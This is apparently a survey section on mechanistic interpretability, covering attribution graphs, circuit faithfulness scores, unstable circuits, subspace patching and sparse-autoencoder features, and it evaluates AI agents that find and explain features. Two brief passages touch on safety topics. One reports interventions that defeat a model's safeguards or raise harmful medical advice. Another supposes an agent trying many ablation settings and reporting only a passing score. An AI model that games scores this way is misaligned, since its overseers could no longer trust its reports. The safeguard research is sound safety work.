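A strong edge to the output doesn't make a feature important either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined how a model detects that researchers have added a concept to its activations. Ablating the 200 transcoder features that most directly promote the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection, but ablating fewer than 200 of the features that directly work against "Yes" cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. An agent that picked features by how directly they promote "Yes" would have missed the ones that affected detection. Ameisen and colleagues found that influence summed over all the paths in a graph predicts the effect of an ablation much better than direct edges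 do.

### Language models that read the graphs

Even after researchers remove the weaker nodes, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People make sense of it by grouping related features into *supernodes* and naming them, which can take one or two hours per graph. Several research teams have given this job to language models.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its graphs use the model's own MLP neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron, ADAG calculates which words in the prompt activate it and which outputs it promotes, then clusters neurons with similar profiles. One language model writes candidate descriptions of each cluster, and another tries to predict the cluster's profile from the description alone.

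By this measure, ADAG's descriptions were about as good as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and better for outputs (0.81 against 0.65), although ADAG could submit the best of 20 attempts. The measure tests only how well a description predicts the profiles, which are themselves gradient estimates, so a description could score perfectly even if the estimates were wrong.

Arora and colleagues also intervened on the clusters. On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "Dallas Texas" cluster to zero lowered this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, as the cluster's label would suggest. Removing most of the other clusters had little effect on the top answers.

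In another experiment, they studied a prompt that sometimes leads the model to give harmful medical advice. Without any intervention, 14 of 50 responses (28%) were harmful.

| ADAG's label for the cluster | Correlation with harmful advice across similar prompts | Harmful when set to zero | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
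| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

When set to zero, the first two of the five clusters behaved as expected from their correlations, but the other three did the opposite. A reader with only the labels and correlations would have predicted the wrong result for those three. For example, such a reader would expect the "medication safety deflection" cluster to protect against harmful advice, but removing it eliminated the harmful responses. Arora and colleagues suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" cluster supports following instructions in general. Zeroing may also have put the neurons in an unusual state.

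*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a simpler method on Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini describes each transcoder feature from five text examples and the tokens it promotes or suppresses, then sorts the descriptions into named supernodes. This costs about 3 to 61 cents per graph.

Readability was measured by asking a language model to pick out which of ten features belonged to a supernode. When GPT-5 mini grouped only the 50 most influential features, the model picked correctly 81% of the time for its supernodes, compared with 67% for supernodes made by people. Guessing would be correct 10% of the time.

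They then tried 100 questions like the Dallas one, where the model has to identify a state or country before it can name the capital. GPT-5 mini found a supernode for this intermediate step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, it overlooked a relevant feature, and in the third, the graph contained no such feature. But GPT-5 mini was also given the question and had surely learned that Dallas is in Texas, so it could tell what to look for.

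The intervention is better evidence. Suppressing the supernodes for the intermediate step lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling them raised it. This confirms that the supernodes affect the answer, but not that the graph has the right path from "Texas" to "Austin". GPT-5 mini couldn't have judged the path, because the method doesn't give it the edges or the features' layers and positions.

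The same researchers also searched 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text for interesting behaviour. In one, the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and river features were active although the text hadn't mentioned water. Patel and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was planning to name a river, since a longer sample continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". They report no intervention for this example. A simple test would be to suppress the river features and check whether "Fork" became less likely.

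Other work on automated annotation also added causal tests late. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. It describes its validation as correlational and leaves ablation and steering for later. The 2026 version, Birardi and Paulo's *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, reports 45,596 interventions that swap one entity for another.

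The system in *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an interpretability agent. It uses several agents to answer questions about a model in plain English by following edges through the model's attribution graph. For each kind of task, the agents receive written instructions and suitable tools, which can include one for steering transcoder features. The researchers tested the system on three safety-related tasks: finding misleading cues that a classifier relies on, uncovering information that a model has learned to withhold, and testing whether changes to a model's internals can defeat its safeguards. It did as well as or better than task-specific methods that don't use the graph.

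These are measures of task success. In the safeguards task, success requires an intervention that changes the model's behaviour, so success shows that the chosen features have an effect, but it doesn't confirm the edges that led the agents to them. In the withheld-information task, the agents might guess the answer from the names of a few active features without using any edges.

Researchers could separate these possibilities with a control that gives the agents the same features but shuffles the edges. If the agents succeed as often, their answers don't depend on the circuit the graph describes.

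## Circuit scores and why several circuits can pass

Patching, gradients and attribution graphs all produce candidate circuits. An agent or a person then decides whether a candidate is good enough to report, usually by a single score, although very different circuits can have the same score.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers usually calculate *faithfulness*, the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit preserves on its own, as

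$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is a metric such as the logit difference, $m(M)$ is the full model's score, $m(C)$ is the score with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything ablated. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (Lasy, Knees and Woltran, 2025) uses this form, with the score on corrupted prompts as $m(\varnothing)$. Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% for the indirect-object circuit with the simpler ratio $m(C)/m(M)$, which gives the same result if the fully ablated model scores 0.

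Faithfulness can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0.5:

| Circuit (invented numbers) | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the heads that favour the right name | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| All the heads that favour the right name, but none that oppose it | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Only heads that oppose the right name | −0.1 | −0.2 |

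An agent should aim for a score close to 1, not the highest score, because scoring above 1 doesn't make a circuit a better explanation. A circuit that scores 1.2 prefers the right name more strongly than the model does, because it leaves out the heads that weaken this preference. It is as far from the model's behaviour as a circuit that scores 0.8. A score of −0.2 means that the circuit does worse than ablating everything.

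An average faithfulness close to 100% can also hide large errors. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, the circuit's are 3 and 1, and the fully ablated model scores 0 on both. Faithfulness is 98% if we average the logit differences first, but 538% if we calculate it for each prompt and then average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found the same kind of gap for the indirect-object circuit, where a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. They recommend checking the worst cases as well as the average.

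Wang and colleagues used two further criteria. A circuit is *complete* if removing any set $K$ of its components from both the circuit and the full model leaves them with about the same score ($m(C \setminus K) \approx m(M \setminus K)$). It is *minimal* if, for every component, removing it changes the score once some set of other components is gone. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so they tested a selection.

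### Two components, either of which is enough

Suppose components A and B each write 3 in favour of the right answer, and the model's logit difference is the larger of the two values. On a corrupted prompt, both write 0. B writes 3 whether or not A is there, unlike a backup component.

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Model's logit difference without the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 3 |
| B alone | 1 | 3 |
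| A and B | 1 | 0 |

Circuits A and B are each perfectly faithful on their own, and no smaller circuit could work. Removing either one from the model leaves the behaviour unchanged, but removing both destroys it.

The circuit containing only A fails the completeness criterion, because removing A lowers that circuit's score to 0 but leaves the full model's score at 3. The circuit with both A and B is complete. It is also minimal in Wang and colleagues' sense, because removing A changes the score once B has been removed. But a search for the *smallest* faithful circuit would never return it, so a report that calls a circuit "minimal" needs to specify which meaning it uses.

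A *sufficiency* test checks whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. A *necessity* test checks whether the model loses the behaviour without the circuit. Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a circuit, which give these logit differences in the example:

| Prompt | Patch | Result if the circuit is right | A alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted values into everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays | 3 (pass) | 3 (pass) |
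| Corrupted | Clean values into the circuit | Behaviour returns | 3 (pass) | 3 (pass) |
| Clean | Corrupted values into the circuit | Behaviour disappears | 3 (fail) | 0 (pass) |
| Corrupted | Clean values into everything outside the circuit | Behaviour stays absent | 3 (fail) | 0 (pass) |

The top two rows test sufficiency and the bottom two test necessity. Each kind of test can use either direction of patching, but the two sufficiency tests aren't interchangeable. Miller and colleagues point out that information from clean values patched into the circuit can still travel through components outside it.

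The direction of patching matters even more for single components. In the example, patching a corrupted value into A alone has no effect, but patching a clean value into A restores the whole behaviour. If the model instead needs both components, so that its logit difference is the smaller of A and B, corrupting A alone destroys the behaviour and restoring A alone has no effect. An agent that patches one component at a time in only one direction will miss both components in one of these two models.

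Joshi and colleagues use the term *equivalence class* for a set of hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. If an agent has run only sufficiency tests, then "A", "B" and "A and B" are in the same class, and the agent has no evidence for choosing among them.

### How the ablation changes the score

Researchers also get different scores for the same circuit when they change the ablation method. Miller and colleagues varied the method that had produced the 87% for the indirect-object circuit. Ablating connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every word position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions outside the circuit. Some combinations scored below 0%. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median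 score well above 100%.

The fraction-of-"x" model illustrates why there may be no single correct score. Its attention head needs the positions of the letters, which it gets through a connection from the input. The positions are the same for every prompt, so the circuit needs that connection under zero ablation but not under resampling. Conmy and colleagues had counted the connection as part of the correct circuit but tested three search algorithms that used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues scored the algorithms against the circuit that resampling requires, all three recovered it perfectly. They conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit has to perform.

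Even with a fixed ablation, a higher score doesn't guarantee a better circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equal-sized circuits found by the same search method. It measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the model's. On 100 other prompts, it measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer (or, on one task, a valid answer). In four tasks on pretrained language models, the more faithful circuit did worse on this second measure in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

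Most of these mistakes were small, lowering agreement by one or two percentage points on average. Zero ablation did much worse in a separate experiment, where Geng and colleagues edited a published circuit for completing a range of years. Faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. Using several metrics helps only partly. In 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons between circuits from the search methods, three faithfulness metrics all ranked the worse circuit higher.

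Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the ablation itself, which gives the circuit's components inputs they wouldn't get in the intact model. When they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 of the misranked pairs, the ranking reversed in 96. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, so this shows that some set can reverse the ranking, not that most would. Their measure of good answers also relies on resampling everything outside the circuit, so it can have the same problem.

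### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations could pass. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to run every possible circuit as a separate network.

They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, and accepted any interpretation that was consistent with the neuron's activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. This is partly because XOR can be computed in different ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". These formulas give the same outputs but have different intermediate steps.

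Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that responded to swapped activations exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which provide little evidence for ruling out explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model has to do many things with the same components, which may narrow the choice further. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid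 circuits in just the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

Some researchers would not mind having several explanations. If their goal is to predict or control the model, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. But someone who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour by deleting A needs to know about B.

### Circuits that change with the sample

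A search can also find different circuits when it uses different samples of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG, a widely used search method that estimates the effect of each connection with integrated gradients. They created 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, and ran the search on each.

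The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either. It averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections with that overlap would share about 72. Newly generated prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.790.

The choice of settings mattered even more in some cases. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on the task of completing a range of years, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 connections. Their outputs differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts respectively, so they looked about equally good. But the circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086.

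Some of the instability is among circuits too inaccurate to accept. On the indirect-object task, the circuits from the same model disagreed with that model on at least 69% of prompts, so their differences from one another are unsurprising.

More data can reduce sampling noise, but it can't settle a choice between A and B when either suffices. An algorithm that always picks A will be stable but never find B. Méloux and colleagues therefore treat instability as consistent with there being several valid explanations, but not as proof of it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 resampled datasets is above 0.8.

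Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee instead of a measurement. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs a circuit search on the rest and repeats this many times. A component is in the circuit if more than a fraction $\tau$ of the runs include it, and out if more than $\tau$ exclude it. Otherwise the method abstains, and the component stays out of the final circuit. With high confidence, no decision to include or exclude a component would change if someone added, removed or replaced up to $r$ examples, where

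$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, $r$ is 5, so the decisions would stay the same after any five edits. The drawback is that each run uses only about a tenth of the examples. In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy.

The guarantee concerns how the search responds to its data, so a stable circuit can still be incomplete. Suppose the behaviour depends on having at least one of A and B. If the search always picks A, the method certifies that A is in the circuit and B is out. If it picks A half the time and B the other half, the method abstains on both and returns an empty circuit.

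### Directions that work only when patched

Researchers also look for circuits made of parts smaller than whole components. A *subspace patch* changes a component's activation only along one or a few directions. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses training to find a direction that changes the output in the desired way when patched.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, warned that such a direction might play no part in the model's normal computation. Their example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units, which have values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$. The first unit is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant (it could affect the output but is always 0), and the third carries the signal.

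Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from a run with input 5:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) in the original run and (5, 0, 5) in the other.
2. We patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. Only the first unit differs between the runs, by 4, and the patch splits this difference between the two units, adding 2 to each.
3. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

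The network behaves as if its input were 5, but the unit that normally carries the signal hasn't changed. The patch used variation in a disconnected unit to switch on a dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to find a direction in the eighth-layer MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to matter. Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole MLP layer raised it by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same check, with its reduction falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

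Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third unit in the toy network, which does carry the signal. After they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the patch produced an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so a good direction failed the check.

That result depends on leaving the remaining direction at its shortened length. If we rescale it to length 1, as a subspace patch normally requires, the output is 5 again. Rescaling the bad direction's remainder also gives 5, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. The check therefore can't separate good from bad in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since one can redescribe its hidden units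 so that the bad direction carries the signal.

The disagreement about GPT-2 is harder to resolve. Wu and colleagues considered the evidence weak because patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a circuit often spreads a signal over several components, so a component that changes the logit difference by nearly half is important even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

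Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if you split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole activation. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In the GPT-2 example, the rest of the MLP's activation would have to offset the learned direction's effect by about 55 percentage points.

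DAS often finds such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained it to match the effect of changing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared. An agent that learns a direction should therefore also patch the entire activation at the same place and report both effects. If the learned direction has the larger effect, the excess isn't extra evidence that the model uses that direction.

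### Searching until a score passes

Suppose someone tells an agent to find a circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. The agent tries A, gets a score of 1 and stops. It then reports that A produces the answer and that B plays no part. The score is correct and reproducible, but a reader would wrongly expect the model to fail without A.

Human researchers also search this way, as when Lasy and colleagues studied how GPT-Neo-125M recites its training data by looking for the smallest circuits that kept at least 85% of the full model's performance. They then tested the circuits on other kinds of text and found a difference they couldn't have found from the threshold alone. Circuits that prevented recitation of Wikipedia text also worked on computer code and emails, while circuits that caused recitation were more specific to the kind of text.

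An agent can make the problem worse by trying many more combinations. If it can ablate heads or connections, use any of three baselines, ablate at all positions or only specific ones, and average in either order, it has 24 possible scores for each circuit. If its report includes only a passing score, readers can't tell how many others failed. We don't know how often agents do this, because HyVE and the agent from Haklay and colleagues both receive the circuit in advance.

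To choose between circuits that pass, an agent needs an experiment whose expected result differs from one circuit to another. It can remove A and B separately and then together. If the candidates come from different samples or settings, it can score all of them on new prompts, using an ablation chosen before it sees any results.

Sometimes both candidate circuits are right, but for different prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from variants of the same task can share few connections and score poorly on each other's prompts. It proposes grouping prompts that the model seems to process similarly and finding a separate circuit for each group. An agent can test such a grouping by scoring every circuit on every group.

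Evidence from neighbouring components helps in assessing a learned direction. Makelov and colleagues calculated which direction in the residual stream would most strongly shift the name mover heads' attention between the two names. They based this on what researchers already knew about those heads rather than searching for a direction with a large effect on the answer. Patching the direction reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, and by 106.5% after they removed the part that counts as disconnected under the check.

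These experiments can leave more than one candidate. All 159 matches in the XOR network had passed every test with swapped activations, so more tests of that kind couldn't separate them. When this happens, an agent should report all the candidates it found and the tests they passed.

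## Features that track a concept and features that control it

Distributed alignment search trains one direction for one purpose. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction, or feature, represents. Attribution graphs use similar features. Agents now search these dictionaries for the feature that best represents a concept, and write descriptions of features for other people to use.

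### From activations to features

An SAE has an encoder, which turns the model's internal state $h$ at one token into a long list of feature activations $z$, and a decoder, which rebuilds the state from that list. *SAGE* (2025), which presents an earlier agent for explaining features, gives the standard form:

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{h} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

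Training sets the weights $W_e$, the constants $b$ and the direction $d_f$ of each feature, and ReLU turns negative values into zeros. The training loss is

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the activations, which keeps most of them at zero. A state from a Portuguese recipe might be reconstructed as the constant $b_{\text{dec}}$ plus 20 times a "Portuguese" direction plus 5 times a "cooking" direction.

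*Steering* adds one of these directions to the state while the model writes:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha d_f$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers compare activations on texts with and without a concept, pick the feature that best separates them, and then steer with it.

This procedure involves two separate claims: that the feature is active when the concept is present, and that changing the feature changes what the model writes. The training loss doesn't connect them, because it doesn't involve the model's output.

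Suppose a model's state consists of two numbers, both 1 on Portuguese text and both 0 on other text. The model's score for continuing in Portuguese is five times the second number. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), and feature B has the direction (0, 1).

| | Activation on Portuguese | Activation on English | Score for Portuguese after steering English text with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
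| Feature B | 1 | 0 | 10 |

An agent that only measures activations can't tell A from B, however many texts it tries.

### Features that detect and features that write

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scored features in two Gemma 2 models on both tracking and control. For each feature, the logit lens was used to list the 20 tokens most associated with its direction. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear on the list. The *output score* measures how much amplifying the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", promotes the best-placed token on the list.

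Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. In the first half of the layers, most had high input scores and output scores near zero, while in the last third the pattern reversed. One layer-8 feature responded to the word "primary". Steering with it did nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature for "hair" had an input score of 0, but steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

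Arad and colleagues report that discarding features with low output scores makes steering two to three times better. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, that figure relies partly on a comparison with another team's published scores. In Arad and colleagues' own runs, the filter raised the steering score by less, from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31.

What activates a feature and what it promotes are often related even when they differ. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 215 features for which their agent, DAFI, had found good descriptions of both. The two descriptions had the same core meaning for only 29.3% of features. For 63.7%, the meanings differed but were clearly related, as with a feature that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu" and "Kauai". The researchers found no connection for the remaining 7%, which include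 a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". Someone who steered with the tourism feature would get roughly what they expected from its activating text, but someone who steered with the "progress" feature would not.

### SAEScientist-Bench

In SAEScientist-Bench, Tan and colleagues asked ten agents to find features in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks cover 17 concepts, including cats, Portuguese, tax filing and weather forecasts. Each task uses layer 9 or layer 20, and three concepts are tested at both. Each layer has a dictionary of 131,072 features, from which the agent must submit the one that best represents the concept.

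The agent writes its own test texts and sends up to 64 at a time to a tool. The tool returns either the most active features or the activations of features that the agent names. After the agent submits a feature, the researchers compare it with an expert reference feature, using texts and prompts that the agent hasn't seen. They calculate three scores:

- **Rank** compares the feature's average position among all features, ordered by activation on texts with the concept, with the expert feature's position. The score is $100 \times 2r_{\text{exp}}/(r_f + r_{\text{exp}})$, so matching the expert gives 100.
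- **Selectivity** is $100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$. AUROC is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. Some controls are deliberately confusing, such as English sentences about Portuguese grammar.
- **Steering** is $100 \times \max\big(0,\ (T_f - \max(T_{\text{base}}, T_{\text{random}}))/4\big)$. Here $T$ is GPT-4o's rating, from 0 to 4, of how strongly the concept appears in the model's answers with the feature added, with no change, and with a random direction added.

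The random direction has the same length as the feature's direction and is applied at the same strength. A large push in any direction can disturb a model's writing, so the score counts only the feature's effect beyond that of the random direction.

| | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
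| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.45 | 92.01 | 29.66 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.25 | 90.90 | 26.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.49 | 86.78 | 22.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.63 | 84.19 | 23.19 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.66 | 84.85 | 24.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

Kimi K3's selectivity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96, close to the expert features' 0.99. The gap is much wider for steering, where the best agent, Grok 4.6, found features that raised the concept rating by an average of 1.3 points out of 4, compared with 2.3 for the expert features.

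The gap concerns which features the agents selected. It doesn't show that they are bad at steering, because they had no chance to steer before submitting a feature. Both layers are also in the first half of the model, where Arad and colleagues found mostly features that detect concepts.

The repeated runs give some idea of how much a steering test would help. Each agent did every task three times. Keeping only the feature that steered best on each task raises Grok 4.6's score from 31.47 to 46.00, which closes more than half of the gap. An agent's own steering tests would be less reliable than choosing by the final scores, but the agent could also test many more than three features.

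### Two searches by Claude Opus 5

On the cat task, Claude Opus 5 had a candidate, feature 19127, that responded to "My cat sleeps on the windowsill" with an activation of 32.92. This was slightly above the expert feature's 30.96. The agent then tested texts that contain the letters "cat" but have nothing to do with the animal:

| Text | Feature 19127 | Expert feature |
|---|---|---|
| A cat on a windowsill | 32.92 | 30.96 |
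| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 was right to reject the candidate, feature 19127, and submit the expert feature, but it was probably wrong that the candidate detects the letters "cat". In its search for a Portuguese feature at the same layer, Kimi K3 measured a feature also numbered 19127 at 35.33 on an English passage about a market and 39.75 on the Spanish version. Neither passage contains the letters "cat". If the two tasks share a dictionary, as the matching layer and size suggest, feature 19127 responds to many kinds of text. A control without those letters would have shown this.

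On the Portuguese task, Claude Opus 5 ran a good test by writing the same short passage in three languages. Its chosen feature had an activation of 3.81 on the Portuguese version, 1.19 on the Spanish and 4.50 on the English. The agent submitted the feature even though it was more active on English than on Portuguese. The feature scored 41.7 for selectivity and 0 for steering. The error was the agent's, since Kimi K3 used the same tool and found the expert feature, which had activations of 26.33 on Kimi K3's Portuguese passage and 0 on the English translation.

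GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature that represents patients' symptoms. Its candidate activated at 70.25 on a patient's social history that mentioned no symptoms, but the agent treated this as negligible in its report. When the researchers steered with the feature and asked the model to introduce itself, it answered as a 32-year-old man with hypertension. Tan and colleagues describe such misreadings as frequent but give examples rather than a count.

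In one run of the Portuguese task, the ten agents chose six different features. The activations below are averages over the benchmark's eight Portuguese sentences, and the last two selectivity scores are calculated from the published activations.

| Chosen by | Activation on Portuguese | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the expert feature) | 18.5 | 100 | 85.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2 | 92 | 84.38 |
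| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.3 | 100 | 88.75 |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 5.7 | 42 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | about 40 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.9 | about 46 | 0 |

How strongly a feature responds to Portuguese is a poor predictor of how well it steers the model. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature steered best of all, even though it responded less strongly than Claude Opus 5's and hundreds of other features were more active on the same sentences. Selectivity separated the features that steered from those that didn't, so more careful activation tests would have been enough to avoid the failures on this task.

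### Are the expert features a fair ceiling?

The expert features had an advantage on selectivity. Some came from ready-made steering settings on Neuronpedia, a public repository of features. For the others, the researchers checked candidates against positive and control texts, then scored the agents on the evaluation texts from that process, which the agents never saw. Part of the six-point gap in selectivity may therefore arise because some expert features were chosen using the test texts.

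The steering comparison also treated the two groups differently. Each expert feature used a strength fixed in advance. For any other feature, a program tried several multiples of the expert's strength on five prompts, discarded those that produced broken text, and kept the one that produced the most words related to the concept. It isn't obvious which group this favours.

The dictionary contains features with higher steering scores than the expert's. GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature scored 88.75, compared with 85.00 for the expert's. The gap was much larger for real estate listings, where the expert feature scored about 39 and two features chosen by agents scored 90 and 94. However, 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers steered with those two features, respectively, were repetitive or incoherent, which the steering score doesn't penalize. The feature that scored 90 was also less selective than the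 expert's, so the more selective feature isn't always better for steering.

The expert features therefore serve better as a reference than as an upper limit. The 26-point steering gap still needs explaining, because it is too large for a few exceptions to cancel. It is puzzling because, apart from the ready-made settings, the published selection procedure mentions only activation tests. Either careful activation tests can find better steering features than the agents found, or whoever chose the reference features had information the agents lacked.

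### Agents that explain features

Other agents start from a given feature and describe it in words. The usual non-agent method comes from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024). A language model reads 40 short texts that activate the feature and writes a description in one attempt. A second model then uses the description to predict which texts activate the feature (*detection*) or to judge whether the tokens marked in a text are the ones that activate it (*fuzzing*).

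*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that improves such descriptions over several rounds. For each hypothesis, the agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, measures the activations, and revises the hypothesis based on the failures. It ranks hypotheses by seven measures, including detection and fuzzing, none of which involves an intervention. The agent can also steer the model, but by default steering doesn't affect the ranking.

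A revised description ranked first for 83.3% of features with Claude 4 Sonnet, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando interpret this as a consistent improvement over one-shot descriptions. But each original description competed against up to four revisions. With four revisions, all as good as the original, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The results for the two stronger models are close to that rate, and the result for GPT-4o mini is well below it. Comparing only the final description with the original would have been a fairer test.

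The case studies also include interventions. The agent had described one feature as responding to Spanish or Hispanic language and culture. Without steering, the model continued "Hello, my name is" with "Michael" and the University of Iowa. Steering the feature changed these to "Carlos" and the University of Costa Rica. This is evidence of how the feature affects the output, which the seven measures couldn't have tested.

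Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a forum post, compared an agent with the one-shot method and with human interpretability researchers on 27 features of Gemma-2-2B. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the automated descriptions and scored all of them. Their summary gives 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for the one-shot method, but the human figure is for detection alone while the other two are averages of three scores. The like-for-like figures are:

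| | Humans | Agent | One-shot method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Average of three scores | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

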